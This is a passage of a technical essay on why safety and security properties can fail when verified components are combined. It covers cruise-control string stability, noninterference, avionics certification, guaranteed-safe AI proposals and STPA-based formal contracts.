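Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen time gap behind the car ahead. If the car ahead holds a steady speed, a well-designed system settles at that gap. When several such cars drive in a line and the first slows briefly, the second reacts a little late, so its gap shrinks, and it has to drive more slowly than the first for a while to restore the gap. The third car therefore has to respond to a larger drop in speed than the second did. The line is string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass along it, and string unstable if they grow, even though each car follows the one ahead stably.

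In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 car models from two makes. Over more than 1,200 miles of driving, each test car followed a lead car through planned changes of speed. The researchers fitted one mathematical model to each car at its shortest gap setting and another at its longest. All 14 mathematical models were string unstable.

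One result was then checked with real cars. Seven identical cars, with their cruise control set to the shortest gap, followed a leader at 50 mph until it slowed to 44. Each follower slowed more than the car in front of it. The last one fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its cruise control works, and the system handed control back to the driver. The initial 6 mph drop in speed had grown to 25 mph, an average increase of about 23 percent per car. The fitted model had predicted a milder slowdown, with the cruise control staying on, so the other models may also understate the problem.

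The test did not compare these systems with human drivers, who also amplify disturbances. Gunter and colleagues note that the cruise control might still do better than people. For most of the cars, simulated disturbances grew more slowly at the longest gap setting.

A stronger requirement on each car would solve the problem. In a simplified version of the researchers' model that leaves out the sensors' delay, a car's acceleration is

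*k*₁(*s* − *s*₀ − *Tv*) + *k*₂(*u* − *v*).

Here *s* is the gap to the car ahead, *s*₀ the gap at a standstill and *T* the chosen time gap. The car's own speed is *v*, and *u* is the speed of the car ahead. The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ determine how strongly the car responds to an error in the gap and to a difference in speed. From this equation one can work out how much of a regular fluctuation in *u* reappears in *v*. The car never amplifies a fluctuation, whether fast or slow, exactly when

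*k*₁*T*² + 2*k*₂*T* ≥ 2.

This condition covers only one car, but if each car passes on no more than it receives, neither does the whole line, whatever its length or mix of makes. With the researchers' fitted values, the left side is between 0.3 and 0.9 for all 14 combinations of car and setting. A manufacturer could raise this value by choosing a longer gap or a stronger response to differences in speed.

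### Secure systems that leak when connected

In the 1980s, researchers working on military computers wanted to build secure networks out of secure machines. These computers handle both secret and public information, and may contain a malicious program that tries to pass secrets to an ordinary user. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) describes one definition of security for them, in which a system is *deducibility secure* if nothing an ordinary user sees can rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs.

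Daryl McCullough, one of the report's authors, had found that this is not enough. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, deals with systems that are secure separately but not when connected. McCullough's example uses two counters, A and B:

1. A and B each send secret messages at random times. A also receives secret inputs from outside.
2. At a random moment, A publicly announces that the count has stopped.
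3. Each counter then announces whether the number of secret messages it has sent and received is odd or even.

A is secure by itself. If it outputs "odd," the user learns nothing about its inputs, because A may have sent any number of messages of its own. The same is true of B. But when A and B send their messages to each other, both counts include every message between them, and only A's count includes the inputs from outside. If one counter outputs "odd" and the other "even," the user knows that an odd number of outside inputs has arrived, so there was at least one.

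The textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* has a smaller example, which needs only one device. The device takes two secret bits, *H*₁ and *H*₂, and a random bit *R*, and publishes

*H*₁ ⊕ *H*₂ ⊕ *R*.

The operation ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two input bits is 1, so combining a bit with itself gives 0. Since *R* is random, the published bit reveals nothing about the secrets. The device also sends *R* out through a secret channel. If someone connects that channel to the second input, *H*₂ equals *R*, the two copies of *R* cancel, and the device publishes *H*₁.

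Both leaks occur because connecting components removes possible executions. This can't violate a property of single executions, but it can violate secrecy, which requires that whatever the user sees could also have come from an execution with a different secret. In the device, the connection removes every execution in which *H*₂ differs from *R*, and those executions are needed to hide *H*₁.

McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994) proves that secrecy, in the sense that public observations rule out no secret inputs, is not a property of single executions. A system that allows every possible execution is perfectly secret, because no observation rules anything out. If secrecy depended only on whether each execution was acceptable, every execution would have to be acceptable, and a system that allowed only some of them would also be secret. But a system that allows only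 the executions in which each secret input reappears as the next public output leaks everything. Secrecy must therefore be what computer scientists call a *hyperproperty*, a property of the whole set of executions.

Feedback causes most of these losses. McLean compared several definitions of security and found that four still held when one system fed another and received nothing back, but only two generally held with feedback. One well-known definition, *noninterference*, requires that removing the secret inputs would leave the public outputs unchanged. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when systems are connected without feedback, and gave a method of connecting systems that preserves it even with feedback.

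Connecting two approved computers can also break a security rule. US rules once limited the range of secrecy levels a computer could handle. A machine with a particular rating was allowed to handle everything from Unclassified to Secret, or from Confidential to Top Secret, but no machine was allowed to handle both Unclassified and Top Secret data. *Multilevel Security* explains that connecting one machine of each kind at the Secret level creates a system that handles both.

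McCullough responded by looking for a better definition. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) presents a property called *restrictiveness*, which also limits what a user can infer. Connecting any collection of restrictive systems produces another restrictive system. Brackin and colleagues based a set of design tools on restrictiveness. McLean later proposed a simpler alternative, *separability*, which is also preserved when systems are connected with feedback. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) cites the original negative result alongside a similar theorem about AI agents.

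### Deadlock and feature interaction

Two automated cars arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. Each is programmed to wait until the other has crossed and then cross immediately, so neither ever moves. The rule against entering the bridge too early still holds when the cars are combined, because it applies to each execution separately and each car obeys it in every environment. But each car's guarantee that it will cross depends on the other crossing first, which never happens.

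A fixed priority, such as letting the northbound car go first, prevents the circular wait. In the seat reservation system that Kopetz and colleagues describe, every process could likewise lock the payment before the seat. Any process that holds the seat then already holds the payment, so it can finish and release both.

Telephone engineers call it *feature interaction* when services that work separately produce an unwanted result together. Suppose a parent blocks calls to an expensive number, and a child then calls a friend whose phone forwards calls to that number. The call goes through. Both services meet their specifications, because the blocking service checks the number the child dialed and the forwarding service sends the call where the friend asked. But the parent wanted to stop the child's calls from reaching the expensive number by any route. A blocking service that checked the final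 destination would still work when someone added forwarding.

### Privacy losses that add up

Some properties weaken by a known amount when components combine. One is *differential privacy*, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 to limit what published statistics reveal about any one person. Let *F* be a procedure that calculates a statistic and adds random noise. It is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible results,

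Pr[*F*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*F*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

Under differential privacy with a small ε, the results are almost equally likely whether or not the database contains a particular person's true record. If an agency publishes one statistic with ε₁ and another with ε₂, the two together satisfy differential privacy with ε₁ + ε₂. Ten statistics at 0.1 each therefore have a total ε of at most 1. One person's record can make any result of a single statistic at most about 11 percent more likely, and any combined result of all ten at most about 2.7 times as likely. These limits hold even if an analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The agency can set a total in advance and stop publishing once it reaches that total.

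Differential privacy is also a hyperproperty, because it compares the results of different possible executions. Hyperproperties can therefore compose. But the addition rule requires fresh noise for every statistic. Suppose one procedure publishes a count plus some noise, and another publishes the same noise. The noise alone reveals nothing about anyone, but subtracting it from the first result gives the exact count. The device that published *H*₁ failed in the same way, by using one random bit twice.

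### Finding a local property that composes

The mistake in all the failures above is to infer that a system has a property *P* because every component has *P*. The counterexamples refute any safety argument that relies on this inference, and they are good evidence for the weaker claim. They don't establish the stronger claim, because the system may still have *P* if every component has a different and usually stronger property *Q*. For example, a line of cars is string stable if no car amplifies a fluctuation, and a network of restrictive computers is restrictive.

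Requiring *Q* may rule out good designs, as the small-gain test does. Rushby makes a similar point about secrecy. Designers can enforce any information-flow requirement with a rule about single executions, such as who may read which file, but the rule may also forbid some harmless behavior.

Rushby's example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a public network. The device must encrypt the content but leave the headers readable so that the network can deliver the messages. If one large program does everything, engineers have to trust all of it. Rushby instead divides the device into parts with one-way connections. The encryption unit must encrypt everything it sends. A second unit passes only data that looks like headers, and only at a low rate. There is no other path from the secret side to the public side. Both rules apply to single executions, so they still hold when engineers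 connect the units, provided that partitioning rules out other paths. The low rate limits how much secret data a malicious program could leak through the headers.

In this design, the local rules came from thinking about the whole device and the secrets it must protect. The condition on cruise control likewise comes from thinking about a line of cars. An engineer can check it on one car, but would have no reason to without considering what happens to the cars behind.

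## Whether explicit environment models are enough

A defender of contracts can answer much of the critique by suggesting that engineers add whatever is missing to the model. For example, they can add a variable for the road surface if a car crashes on a wet road, or a guarantee about timing if a signal can arrive late. Once the model contains the environment and the interactions, engineers can treat avoiding a dangerous interaction as another property to prove.

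Rushby's work is a good test of this reply, because he wants modular methods to succeed and has thought hard about why they fail.

### How a verified system can still fail

Besides requirements that nobody thought to state, Rushby blames interactions that engineers overlooked. Suppose they prove that components *A* and *B* together deliver a property *P*, and that *A* and *C* together deliver *Q*. When all three run together, *P* may fail because *C*, perhaps when it breaks down, disturbs *A* and *B*. Adding a component to a model can only remove behaviors, but the real *C* affects *A* and *B* in a way the model leaves out.

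Rushby's *Composing Safe Systems* (2011) divides overlooked interactions into those that use an unanticipated pathway and those in which a component does something unexpected on a known pathway.

Three imaginary accidents with the braking car illustrate the differences. In the first, the engineers' only stated requirement is that the car must stop before an obstacle. At 20 meters per second, the car mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, brakes at 8 meters per second squared and stops within 25 meters. A truck is following 20 meters behind at the same speed. Its driver takes one second to react and then slows at 5 meters per second squared, so the truck needs 20 + 40 = 60 meters to stop but has only 45. It hits the car at about 44 km/h, although the proof that the car stops before obstacles is still correct.

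The second accident involves an unforeseen pathway. Suppose the perception module works out distance from the angle at which it sees the foot of an obstacle, and assumes that the camera is level. For a camera at height *h* and an obstacle at distance *d*, the angle θ below the horizontal satisfies

tan θ = *h*/*d*.

With the camera 1.5 meters above the road and the obstacle 25 meters away, the angle down to the obstacle is 3.4 degrees. Hard braking tips the car's nose down by one degree, so the module measures 2.4 degrees and reports a distance of 35 meters. If the planner brakes only for obstacles closer than 30 meters, it releases the brakes. Braking caused the perception error through the car's suspension, which none of the contracts mention.

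In the third accident, the camera's image freezes. The perception module keeps analyzing the same picture and reporting an obstacle 40 meters away. The distance signal is a known pathway, and each message is plausible and on time. But the car travels 20 meters every second while the distance sent to the planner stays at 40 meters.

Contracts can express all three problems. An engineer could add the truck, the tilt of the camera and the age of the image to the model, and the proofs would then fail until someone changed the design. Sometimes engineers can do better still and guard against a pathway or a behavior without imagining it first.

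### Partitioning blocks what nobody listed

In older airliners, each function had its own computers. A faulty autopilot could send bad data to the flight management system but could not stop it from calculating. *Integrated modular avionics* saves weight, power and wiring by running many functions on shared computers and networks, but this removes the barrier that separate computers provided.

Partitioning restores the barrier between programs. A small, heavily checked layer of software called a *separation kernel* controls each program's access to memory and processor time, and extra hardware controls access to the network. A configuration file, often many megabytes long, lists which programs may communicate, and the system blocks all other communication. Engineers therefore don't have to think of each forbidden pathway, which they would have to do if they added interactions to a model one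 at a time.

By itself, partitioning can guarantee only that information does not flow where it shouldn't, but most safety properties also depend on what the programs compute. Partitioning also covers only the computers. Rushby's *Modular Certification* (2001) gives the example of Concorde's tires. The tires normally affect the rest of the aircraft by carrying its weight and, after takeoff, by giving off heat inside the wheel bay, so engineers check properties such as their strength and how well they disperse water. But a disintegrating tire can also pierce the fuel tanks in Concorde's wings. The same tire might pose no such danger on another aircraft, and engineers can find out only by examining it on that aircraft.

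Rushby calls this a compelling argument against certifying components in isolation, at least as a general method. Partitioning would not help with the tilting camera either, because the disturbance travels through the body of the car.

### Assumptions about components that have failed

His narrower proposal is to certify a software function for a particular aircraft, using assumptions in place of the other software. So the physical aircraft stays in the analysis. One of his examples pairs an engine controller with the controller of the thrust reverser, which directs the engine's exhaust forward to slow the aircraft after landing.

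Verification normally checks whether things work correctly, but certification also covers whether they can go badly wrong after something else has failed. Rushby therefore gives each component *normal* assumptions and guarantees, and one or more sets of *abnormal* ones for when something has failed. The thrust reverser may normally use sensor data from the engine controller. If the data stop or become corrupt, the reverser must still behave safely, perhaps assuming only that the engine remains under control.

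Engineers also write down a *fault hypothesis*, which states the kinds and numbers of faults that each component must cope with. For every combination of faults it allows, they have to prove three things:

- *Safe function:* the component does its own job safely.
- *True guarantees:* it delivers at least one of its normal or abnormal guarantees.
- *Controlled failure:* a fault in one component does not cause a worse fault in another.

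Rushby makes the last condition exact by assigning each guarantee a level. Level 0 is for normal operation, and higher levels are for weaker guarantees. He grades internal faults in the same way. If a component has internal faults of severity *i*, and all its neighbors deliver guarantees at level *i* or better, then it must also deliver level *i* or better. Without this condition, one component's weaker guarantee could weaken a second component's, which could then weaken the first one's further.

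For the frozen camera, the perception module's abnormal guarantee might be to mark its estimate as invalid within a tenth of a second, and the planner's might be to warn the driver and slow the car gently. Rushby also warns against letting one component control another's progress. A planner that waited for a fresh estimate before doing anything would stop working when the camera did. He mentions an old avionics trick in which the receiver sets a value to zero after reading it, so a nonzero value at the next read shows that the sender has updated it. This would not expose the frozen image, because the module still sends a new message each time, so the planner needs the time at which the camera took the picture.

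This method still relies on foresight, because somebody has to include a frozen image in the fault hypothesis. Rushby points out that engineers can sometimes do without that foresight by proving that a component is safe whatever its neighbors do, even if they behave as though malicious. The planner in our car can't meet that standard with a single source of information. If the distance estimate could be anything, no rule could make the car brake for every obstacle and never brake on a clear road. A radar that measured distance independently might help, but then the proof would have to assume that the radar and the camera are not both wrong.

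### Four meanings of "flaps extended"

Fleming and Leveson, in *Improving Hazard Analysis and Certification of Integrated Modular Avionics*, accept that partitioning is valuable and necessary, but they object to the belief that partitioning and an interface document are enough to isolate functions from one another. Their main example is the "flaps extended" signal, which can have four meanings. Flaps extend from the wing to give more lift at low speed. Both the flaps and the pilot's lever have notches, the first two of which are "up" and "1."

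| The signal is true when | In normal extension | If the hydraulics have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Both flaps have reached notch 1 or beyond | True after 5 to 10 seconds | Stays false |
| Both flaps have left the "up" notch | True almost at once | Stays false |
| The lever has reached notch 1 or beyond | True when the lever gets there | True, though the flaps have not moved |
| The lever has left the "up" notch | True when the lever moves | True, though the flaps have not moved |

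Two functions need the signal to mean different things. The thrust reverser controller needs to know whenever the flaps are not fully stowed, because the exhaust could hit them. The flight deck display should tell the crew that the flaps are out only when they have fully reached the notch. If the signal means that the flaps have fully reached the notch, the display is right, but the controller could turn on the reverser while the flaps are still moving. If it means that the flaps are not fully stowed, the controller is right, but the crew may think the flaps are fully out several seconds too early. No data pass between the controller and the display, so an engineer might take them to be independent.

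Fleming and Leveson also object to Rushby's idea of a *composition framework*, an architecture that controls all interaction between components. Rushby wants it to ensure that adding a component preserves what was already true, that the system's properties follow from those of its components alone, and that substituting a better component never makes the system worse. Fleming and Leveson reply that deriving system properties from component properties may conflict with emergence, since safety is a property of the whole system. The resonant circuit example is already an answer to this general objection, and the signal example is a much better argument.

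A contract would catch the problem if its terms referred to the flaps' position, not just the signal's name. The flap system might guarantee that the signal is true exactly when both flaps have reached notch 1. The thrust reverser controller would assume that a false signal means the flaps are stowed. The check would fail because the flaps may be partway out when the signal is false, so the guarantee doesn't imply the assumption. If the supplier later based the signal on the lever position instead, the guarantee would change and engineers would have to run the check again.

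Fleming and Leveson's proposed remedy collects much the same information. They list every variable that appears in more than one controller's process model and ask what each controller needs it to mean. Where the meanings conflict, they change the design and redo the parts of the hazard analysis that the change affects. They worked through their example by hand, which they admit could be a significant limitation for larger systems. Either method works only if someone asks what the signal physically means.

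### A Boeing 747 at takeoff

Their other case is a real incident, which the South African Civil Aviation Authority investigated. As a Boeing 747-400 lifted its nose to take off, a group of flaps on the front edge of its wings retracted by itself for about 23 seconds. The crew received unexpected stall warnings and did not know the flaps had moved. They kept the aircraft flying until the flaps extended again.

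The 747-400 was designed to retract these flaps automatically if it received "reverser unlocked" signals from both inner engines or both outer engines, because exhaust from the thrust reversers can strike the flaps on landing and wear them out sooner. Here the signals from the two inner engines were false, and investigators found no evidence that the reversers had deployed. They concluded that nobody had identified this possibility when the retraction logic was amended.

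An ordinary contract would probably have missed the danger. If the signals are true, as the flap logic assumes, the reversers operate only on the ground, where retracting the flaps is harmless. Rushby's abnormal assumptions could have exposed the danger, but only if the fault hypothesis allowed two false signals at once, and engineers might have dismissed that combination as too unlikely.

A proof that assumed nothing about the signals would have been a better check. The engineers could have required that these flaps never retract automatically during takeoff, then tried to prove that the retraction logic met this requirement for every possible combination of signals. The proof would have failed at once, even if no one could explain how two false signals might arise. To write the requirement, the engineers needed to recognize only that losing these flaps at takeoff is dangerous. STPA looks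 for constraints of this kind, and a formal check could have made good use of this one.

Rushby cites the same incident in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) as an example of interactions so complex that examining the complete aircraft may not reveal them. He sees this as a reason to develop modular certification rather than abandon it. But he reports that essentially all failures of flight software come from improper requirements and none from programming errors, which matches Leveson's experience. His evidence is incident reports and anecdotes, because manufacturers do not publish their internal data. He suggests that formal tools can help engineers search for missing requirements.

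He also recommends checking that a system meets its safety requirements while it runs. If the monitor raises an alarm, other systems ignore the faulty function, so the result is no action instead of a wrong one. This works well for automatic flap retraction but less well for emergency brakes.

### When a larger model improves the design

No model can include everything, and most additions would make no difference. In *Does It Pay to Extend the Perimeter of a World Model?*, Damm and Finkbeiner ask when an addition is worth the effort. A *world model* predicts what happens when the system acts, and its *perimeter* is the set of outside phenomena it includes.

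Damm and Finkbeiner's example is a driver assistance system whose first aim is to keep the car safe and whose second is to avoid braking. The simple model includes obstacles, braking and sudden tire damage, but no lanes. They compare three strategies: never braking, braking after every warning, and braking all the time. None can guarantee safety, because tire damage can make the car unsafe under any of them. They therefore ask which strategy *dominates* the others, meaning that it does at least as well for every sequence of disturbances.

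Braking all the time can't be dominant, because the car then brakes even when there is no danger. The simple model isn't enough to choose between the other two strategies, because braking after a warning is necessary if the obstacle is in the car's lane and unnecessary if it is in another. A larger model includes lanes, and the car receives a warning only when the obstacle is in its lane. Braking after every warning is then dominant, which makes the larger model worthwhile.

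Damm and Finkbeiner call a model *optimal* if it has a strategy that remains dominant however much detail designers add. They prove that a computer can check whether a model is optimal and, if so, construct the strategy. This gives designers a reason to stop adding detail long before the model is complete. Whether the system can sense everything in the model is a separate question, since a designer may include trucks in the model of a car that cannot detect what is behind it.

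But the check would not have found the truck. In this theory, added detail may rule out outcomes that the original model allows but may not add new ones. In the model with lanes, a car that brakes after a warning stays safe unless a tire is damaged. A truck that hits the braking car contradicts the model, so it doesn't count as added detail, and the model passes as optimal without it. The check works better when designers admit what they don't know. If their model allowed for false warnings and left open whether braking on a clear road is safe, no strategy would stay dominant. The designers would know that they had left out something important, but not what it was.

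### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious version of the reply applies it to AI in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of safety-critical AI should have to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety. The 17 authors include Clark Barrett, who helped verify the simulated braking car, and Sanjit Seshia, who helped develop parametric contracts. Their proposal has three parts:

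- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
- A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, allow too much rather than too little. For example, it can allow a set of possible human behaviors instead of predicting exactly what a person will do. The proof must then cover every behavior in the set.

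For a self-driving car, the world model would include the car's other components, nearby vehicles and people, and the weather. Monitors would check that the model's assumptions still hold while the car is driving. If an assumption failed, a backup system with a smaller set of safety rules would take over, because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

Such monitors could catch some problems that nobody had predicted. When our tilted camera makes the measured distance to a stationary obstacle jump from 25 to 35 meters, a monitor could flag the change as impossible, even with no information about suspensions. It would not detect the truck unless the model included traffic behind the car and a sensor covered that traffic.

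Dalrymple and colleagues themselves take up the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. They first reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for *n* steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This bound weakens quickly for a system that acts often. The simulated braking car makes 20 decisions a second, or 72,000 an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for an hour's driving is only about 93 percent. The actual risk may be much lower, but the proof doesn't show that. Someone also has to estimate ε, presumably by testing the model, and the paper warns that tests are a poor guide when conditions change.

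Their second reply is that an AI system must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably before it can threaten humanity, and that if such plans are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This partly answers the claim that the world is unpredictable in principle, but people might be unable to check the AI's own model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible for a model of human behavior to be both highly accurate and understandable. The argument also doesn't apply to simpler systems such as emergency brakes, which can kill someone without planning anything.

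Finally, they point out that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the model down, but someone still has to find what it leaves out, as with STPA.

Dalrymple took the idea to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose Safeguarded AI program has since changed direction. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected. The program therefore dropped its plan to fund a team developing specialized AI for the work, and broadened its mathematical tools to cover areas such as software and hardware verification. In the program's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that £18 million moved into those tools. The program had originally hoped for a consensus that powerful AI should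 act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its output. Ammann now considers a timely international agreement on this less likely, and the program's first applications are in cybersecurity.

One possible application is a formally verified firewall to protect the connections that power grids and water systems use. Dalrymple chose such targets partly because results are needed soon and feedback is faster in information technology. Their environments are also easier to model. A proof can cover every message that could reach a firewall, but not everything that could happen to a car on a road.

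As AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to their assumptions. Ammann writes that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions," and the program is funding tools to help people find hidden assumptions and troublesome cases. Even a firewall has assumptions that are easy to miss. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs about the software did not cover. As a remedy, they describe extending the proofs down to the processors, memory and sensors, and building in tamper detection.

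## From an STPA control structure to formal contracts

STPA produces sentences such as "the planner does not request braking as the car approaches a stationary obstacle," but a proof tool needs formulas. If engineers can translate these sentences into formulas, the hazard analysis can supply requirements and assumptions that contract theory leaves engineers to find for themselves, and a tool can check a design against them.

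### Listing every context

John Thomas, who later wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, worked out much of this translation in a doctoral thesis. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, divides an unsafe control action into four parts:

(controller, type, action, context).

The type is "provided" or "not provided." The context is a combination of values for the variables in the controller's process model. For an automatic train door, one entry is (door controller, provided, open doors, train is moving).

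The variables come from the hazards. Thomas lists three for the door: it closes on someone in the doorway, it opens while the train is moving or outside a station, or people cannot get out in an emergency. The controller therefore needs to know whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, whether the train is lined up with a platform and whether someone is in the doorway. Four variables with two values each give 2⁴ = 16 contexts. For each one, the analyst records in a *context table* whether giving the command would be hazardous and whether withholding it would. Merging similar rows leaves six for the command to open the doors:

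| Train | Emergency | At platform | Doorway | Opening hazardous? | Not opening hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Either | Either | Yes | No |
| Moving | Yes | Either | Either | Yes | No |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | Either | No | Yes |
| Stopped | No | No | Either | Yes | No |
| Stopped | No | Yes | Person | No | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Yes | Clear | No | No |

Further columns cover timing. For example, in an emergency on a stopped train, opening the doors is right but opening them too late is hazardous.

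A computer can list the candidates. The door controller has four commands (open, stop opening, close, stop closing), so there are 4 × 2 × 16 = 128 combinations of command, type and context. People usually have to decide which are hazardous, because nobody has a complete model of the system early in its design. Thomas describes this as trimming, because the team removes harmless entries and never has to add any. That is true as long as the list of variables and their values is complete.

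In 2011, the procedure also revealed hazardous actions that earlier analyses had missed, and STPA's developers added "applied too long" to the method's types of unsafe control action.

### When no action is safe

Once the table is full, a program can derive requirements from it. For a given command and a context *c*, let *P*(*c*) mean that providing the command is hazardous, *N*(*c*) that not providing it is hazardous, and *R*(*c*) that the controller must provide it. A safe controller needs

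*P*(*c*) → ¬*R*(*c*)  and  *N*(*c*) → *R*(*c*).

If *P* and *N* are both true in some context, no controller can meet both conditions, so engineers have to change the design or accept one of the hazards. Thomas adds a similar check for conflicts between safety and function. If the system needs a command to do its job in a context where the command is hazardous, the program flags the conflict. For example, a railway might want train doors to start opening just before the train stops, to save a few seconds at each station.

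Thomas found a harder conflict in a nuclear power plant, where a valve can isolate a steam generator from the rest of the steam system. If a tube in the generator ruptures, radioactive coolant mixes with the generator's own water, and closing the valve helps to contain it. But closing the valve reduces the reactor's cooling, so if the backup cooling is inadequate, either choice is hazardous. Thomas assumes that it may be best to leave the valve open until operators can control the temperature by other means, and asks specialists to review this assumption.

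The check depends on what people put in the table. Thomas calls an emergency on a moving train a conflict, since opening the doors could injure passengers and keeping them shut could trap them in a fire. One remedy is to let passengers escape into the next car while the train brakes. Yet Thomas's table marks "not opening" as safe whenever the train is moving, so the program would not report a conflict. Thomas may have already assumed such a remedy when filling in the table.

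### A formula and a counterexample

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a notation for statements about sequences of steps. In LTL, G means "at every step," so the first two rows of the table give the requirement

G(*moving* → ¬*open*).

A *model checker* is a program that explores everything a model of the design can do. If some sequence of steps violates the formula, the checker outputs that sequence as a *counterexample*.

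Suppose the door controller opens the doors when a passenger presses a button, but only if its process model shows the train stopped at a platform. If the model of the design gives the controller instant, perfect knowledge of the train's motion, the formula holds. If speed readings arrive one step late, the model checker can find this counterexample:

1. The train is standing at the platform, and the controller's process model says "stopped."
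2. The train starts to move, and a passenger presses the button. The controller still has the old reading, so it sends the command to open the doors.

The controller followed the table according to its process model, but the process model was out of date. An analyst looking for loss scenarios in STPA's last step should find the same problem.

### Deriving the contract

The counterexample shows what the contract has to assume. Let *m* mean that the train is moving, *s* that the controller's process model says it is moving, and *o* that the controller sends the command to open. An engineer can check the following from the controller's program alone:

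G(*s* → ¬*o*).

The safety constraint is about the actual train, so it is G(*m* → ¬*o*). To get from one to the other, the engineer needs the assumption

G(*m* → *s*),

which says that whenever the train is moving, the controller's process model says so. The contract's guarantee is thus the unsafe control action with a "not" in front of it, and its assumption rules out the loss scenario.

The table's third row requires the doors to open in an emergency once the train has stopped. This requirement needs different assumptions, namely that the controller receives the alarm and that its process model shows the train as stopped. A speed sensor that reports "moving" whenever it breaks satisfies G(*m* → *s*), but the doors would stay shut during a fire on a stopped train. An engineer who derived only the first contract might consider that sensor safe.

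Many such assumptions follow mechanically from the table. For each variable, Thomas considers whether the correct signal might be missing, late, or replaced by a wrong one. People still have to work out why that would happen. A fire detector might fail after years without a fire, be overwhelmed by other gases, or be the wrong type. Thomas turns these causes into requirements, such as testing the sensor at fixed intervals and providing a manual emergency lever. In a contract-based design, many of these would become guarantees that the sensor's supplier has to give. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (2023), which uses logic programs to look for loss scenarios, quotes a description of this creative step as "the usual 'magic' one."

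The door mechanism can also carry out a correct command badly, so it needs its own contract, perhaps a guarantee to open the doors within two seconds of a command and never without one. The two contracts still do not rule out the hazard of open doors on a moving train, because the controller might open the doors correctly at a platform and the train might then leave before they close. Preventing this requires a guarantee from the train's drive system.

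For example, the drive could guarantee not to start without a release signal from the door controller, which gives the signal only while the doors are closed. Before opening the doors, the controller would withdraw the release and then wait for a new speed reading, taken after the withdrawal. If that reading showed the train stopped, a late signal could no longer cause the accident in the counterexample. The new design still assumes that the brakes hold, because a train on a slope can roll without its motors.

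### Hazards as assumptions in reverse

Rushby had already shown how a model checker can help engineers find assumptions early in a design. His example is a *self-checking pair*, a common protection against random hardware faults. A distributor sends the same input to two identical processors, which calculate the same function *f*. A checker passes on the result if the outputs agree and raises an alarm if they differ.

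Rushby started with no assumptions and asked the model checker whether the pair could deliver a wrong result without an alarm. Each counterexample revealed a missing assumption, which he added before trying again. The pair works if all four of these hold:

- If both processors are faulty, their outputs differ.
- If the distributor sends different wrong inputs to two working processors, their outputs differ.
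- If the distributor sends the correct input to a faulty processor and a wrong one to a working processor, their outputs differ.
- If both processors receive the same input, it is the correct one.

A distributor can send different values even if it is only a soldered joint between wires. A bad joint may weaken the voltage so that one processor reads it as 1 and the other as 0.

A faulty processor combined with another fault may be improbable enough to accept. The designers can remove the assumption about different wrong inputs to working processors by having each processor send the checker its input as well as its output. The checker then raises the alarm when it detects that the inputs differ. Anyone using the design still has to consider the remaining case, in which the distributor sends the same wrong value to both processors.

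Rushby left *f* unspecified. If he had chosen an easy function such as *f*(*x*) = *x* + 1, as engineers often do to simplify an early model, the model checker would have missed the problem. Different inputs to that function always give different outputs, so two working processors with different inputs would never agree. But a function that outputs only "brake" or "do not brake" gives the same answer for many different distances.

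For Rushby, a scenario that defeats the design is a hazard and its negation is an assumption, so hazard analysis and the discovery of assumptions are two ways of describing the same activity. This is also why STPA and contracts fit together. But the model checker found only problems that the model allowed. To keep the example simple, Rushby assumed that the example's checker was perfect, so no counterexample could involve a fault in it.

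### What researchers have built

In *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA*, Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and Leveson (2015) connected STPA to a model checker and software tests, and tried the method on adaptive cruise control. The command to accelerate had 72 contexts. They reduced these to 12 by requiring only that every pair of values appear together at least once, and then to six with rules about when the cruise control is off.

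The reduction saves work but can miss hazards that depend on three conditions at once. The variables included four operating modes, three values for distance and three for speed, giving 36 combinations. Twelve rows can cover at most 12 of them, leaving out at least 24.

The model checker found no violations. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues explain that they had built the model from the same safety requirements they were checking. The result therefore shows that the model agreed with the requirements, but not that either was right. Translating requirements into formulas can also introduce errors. One requirement in the paper specifies when the car should *not* accelerate, but its formula specifies when the car must accelerate, so a controller that always accelerated would satisfy it. This may be only a mislabeled example, but a model checker cannot detect whether a formula means what its author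 intended.

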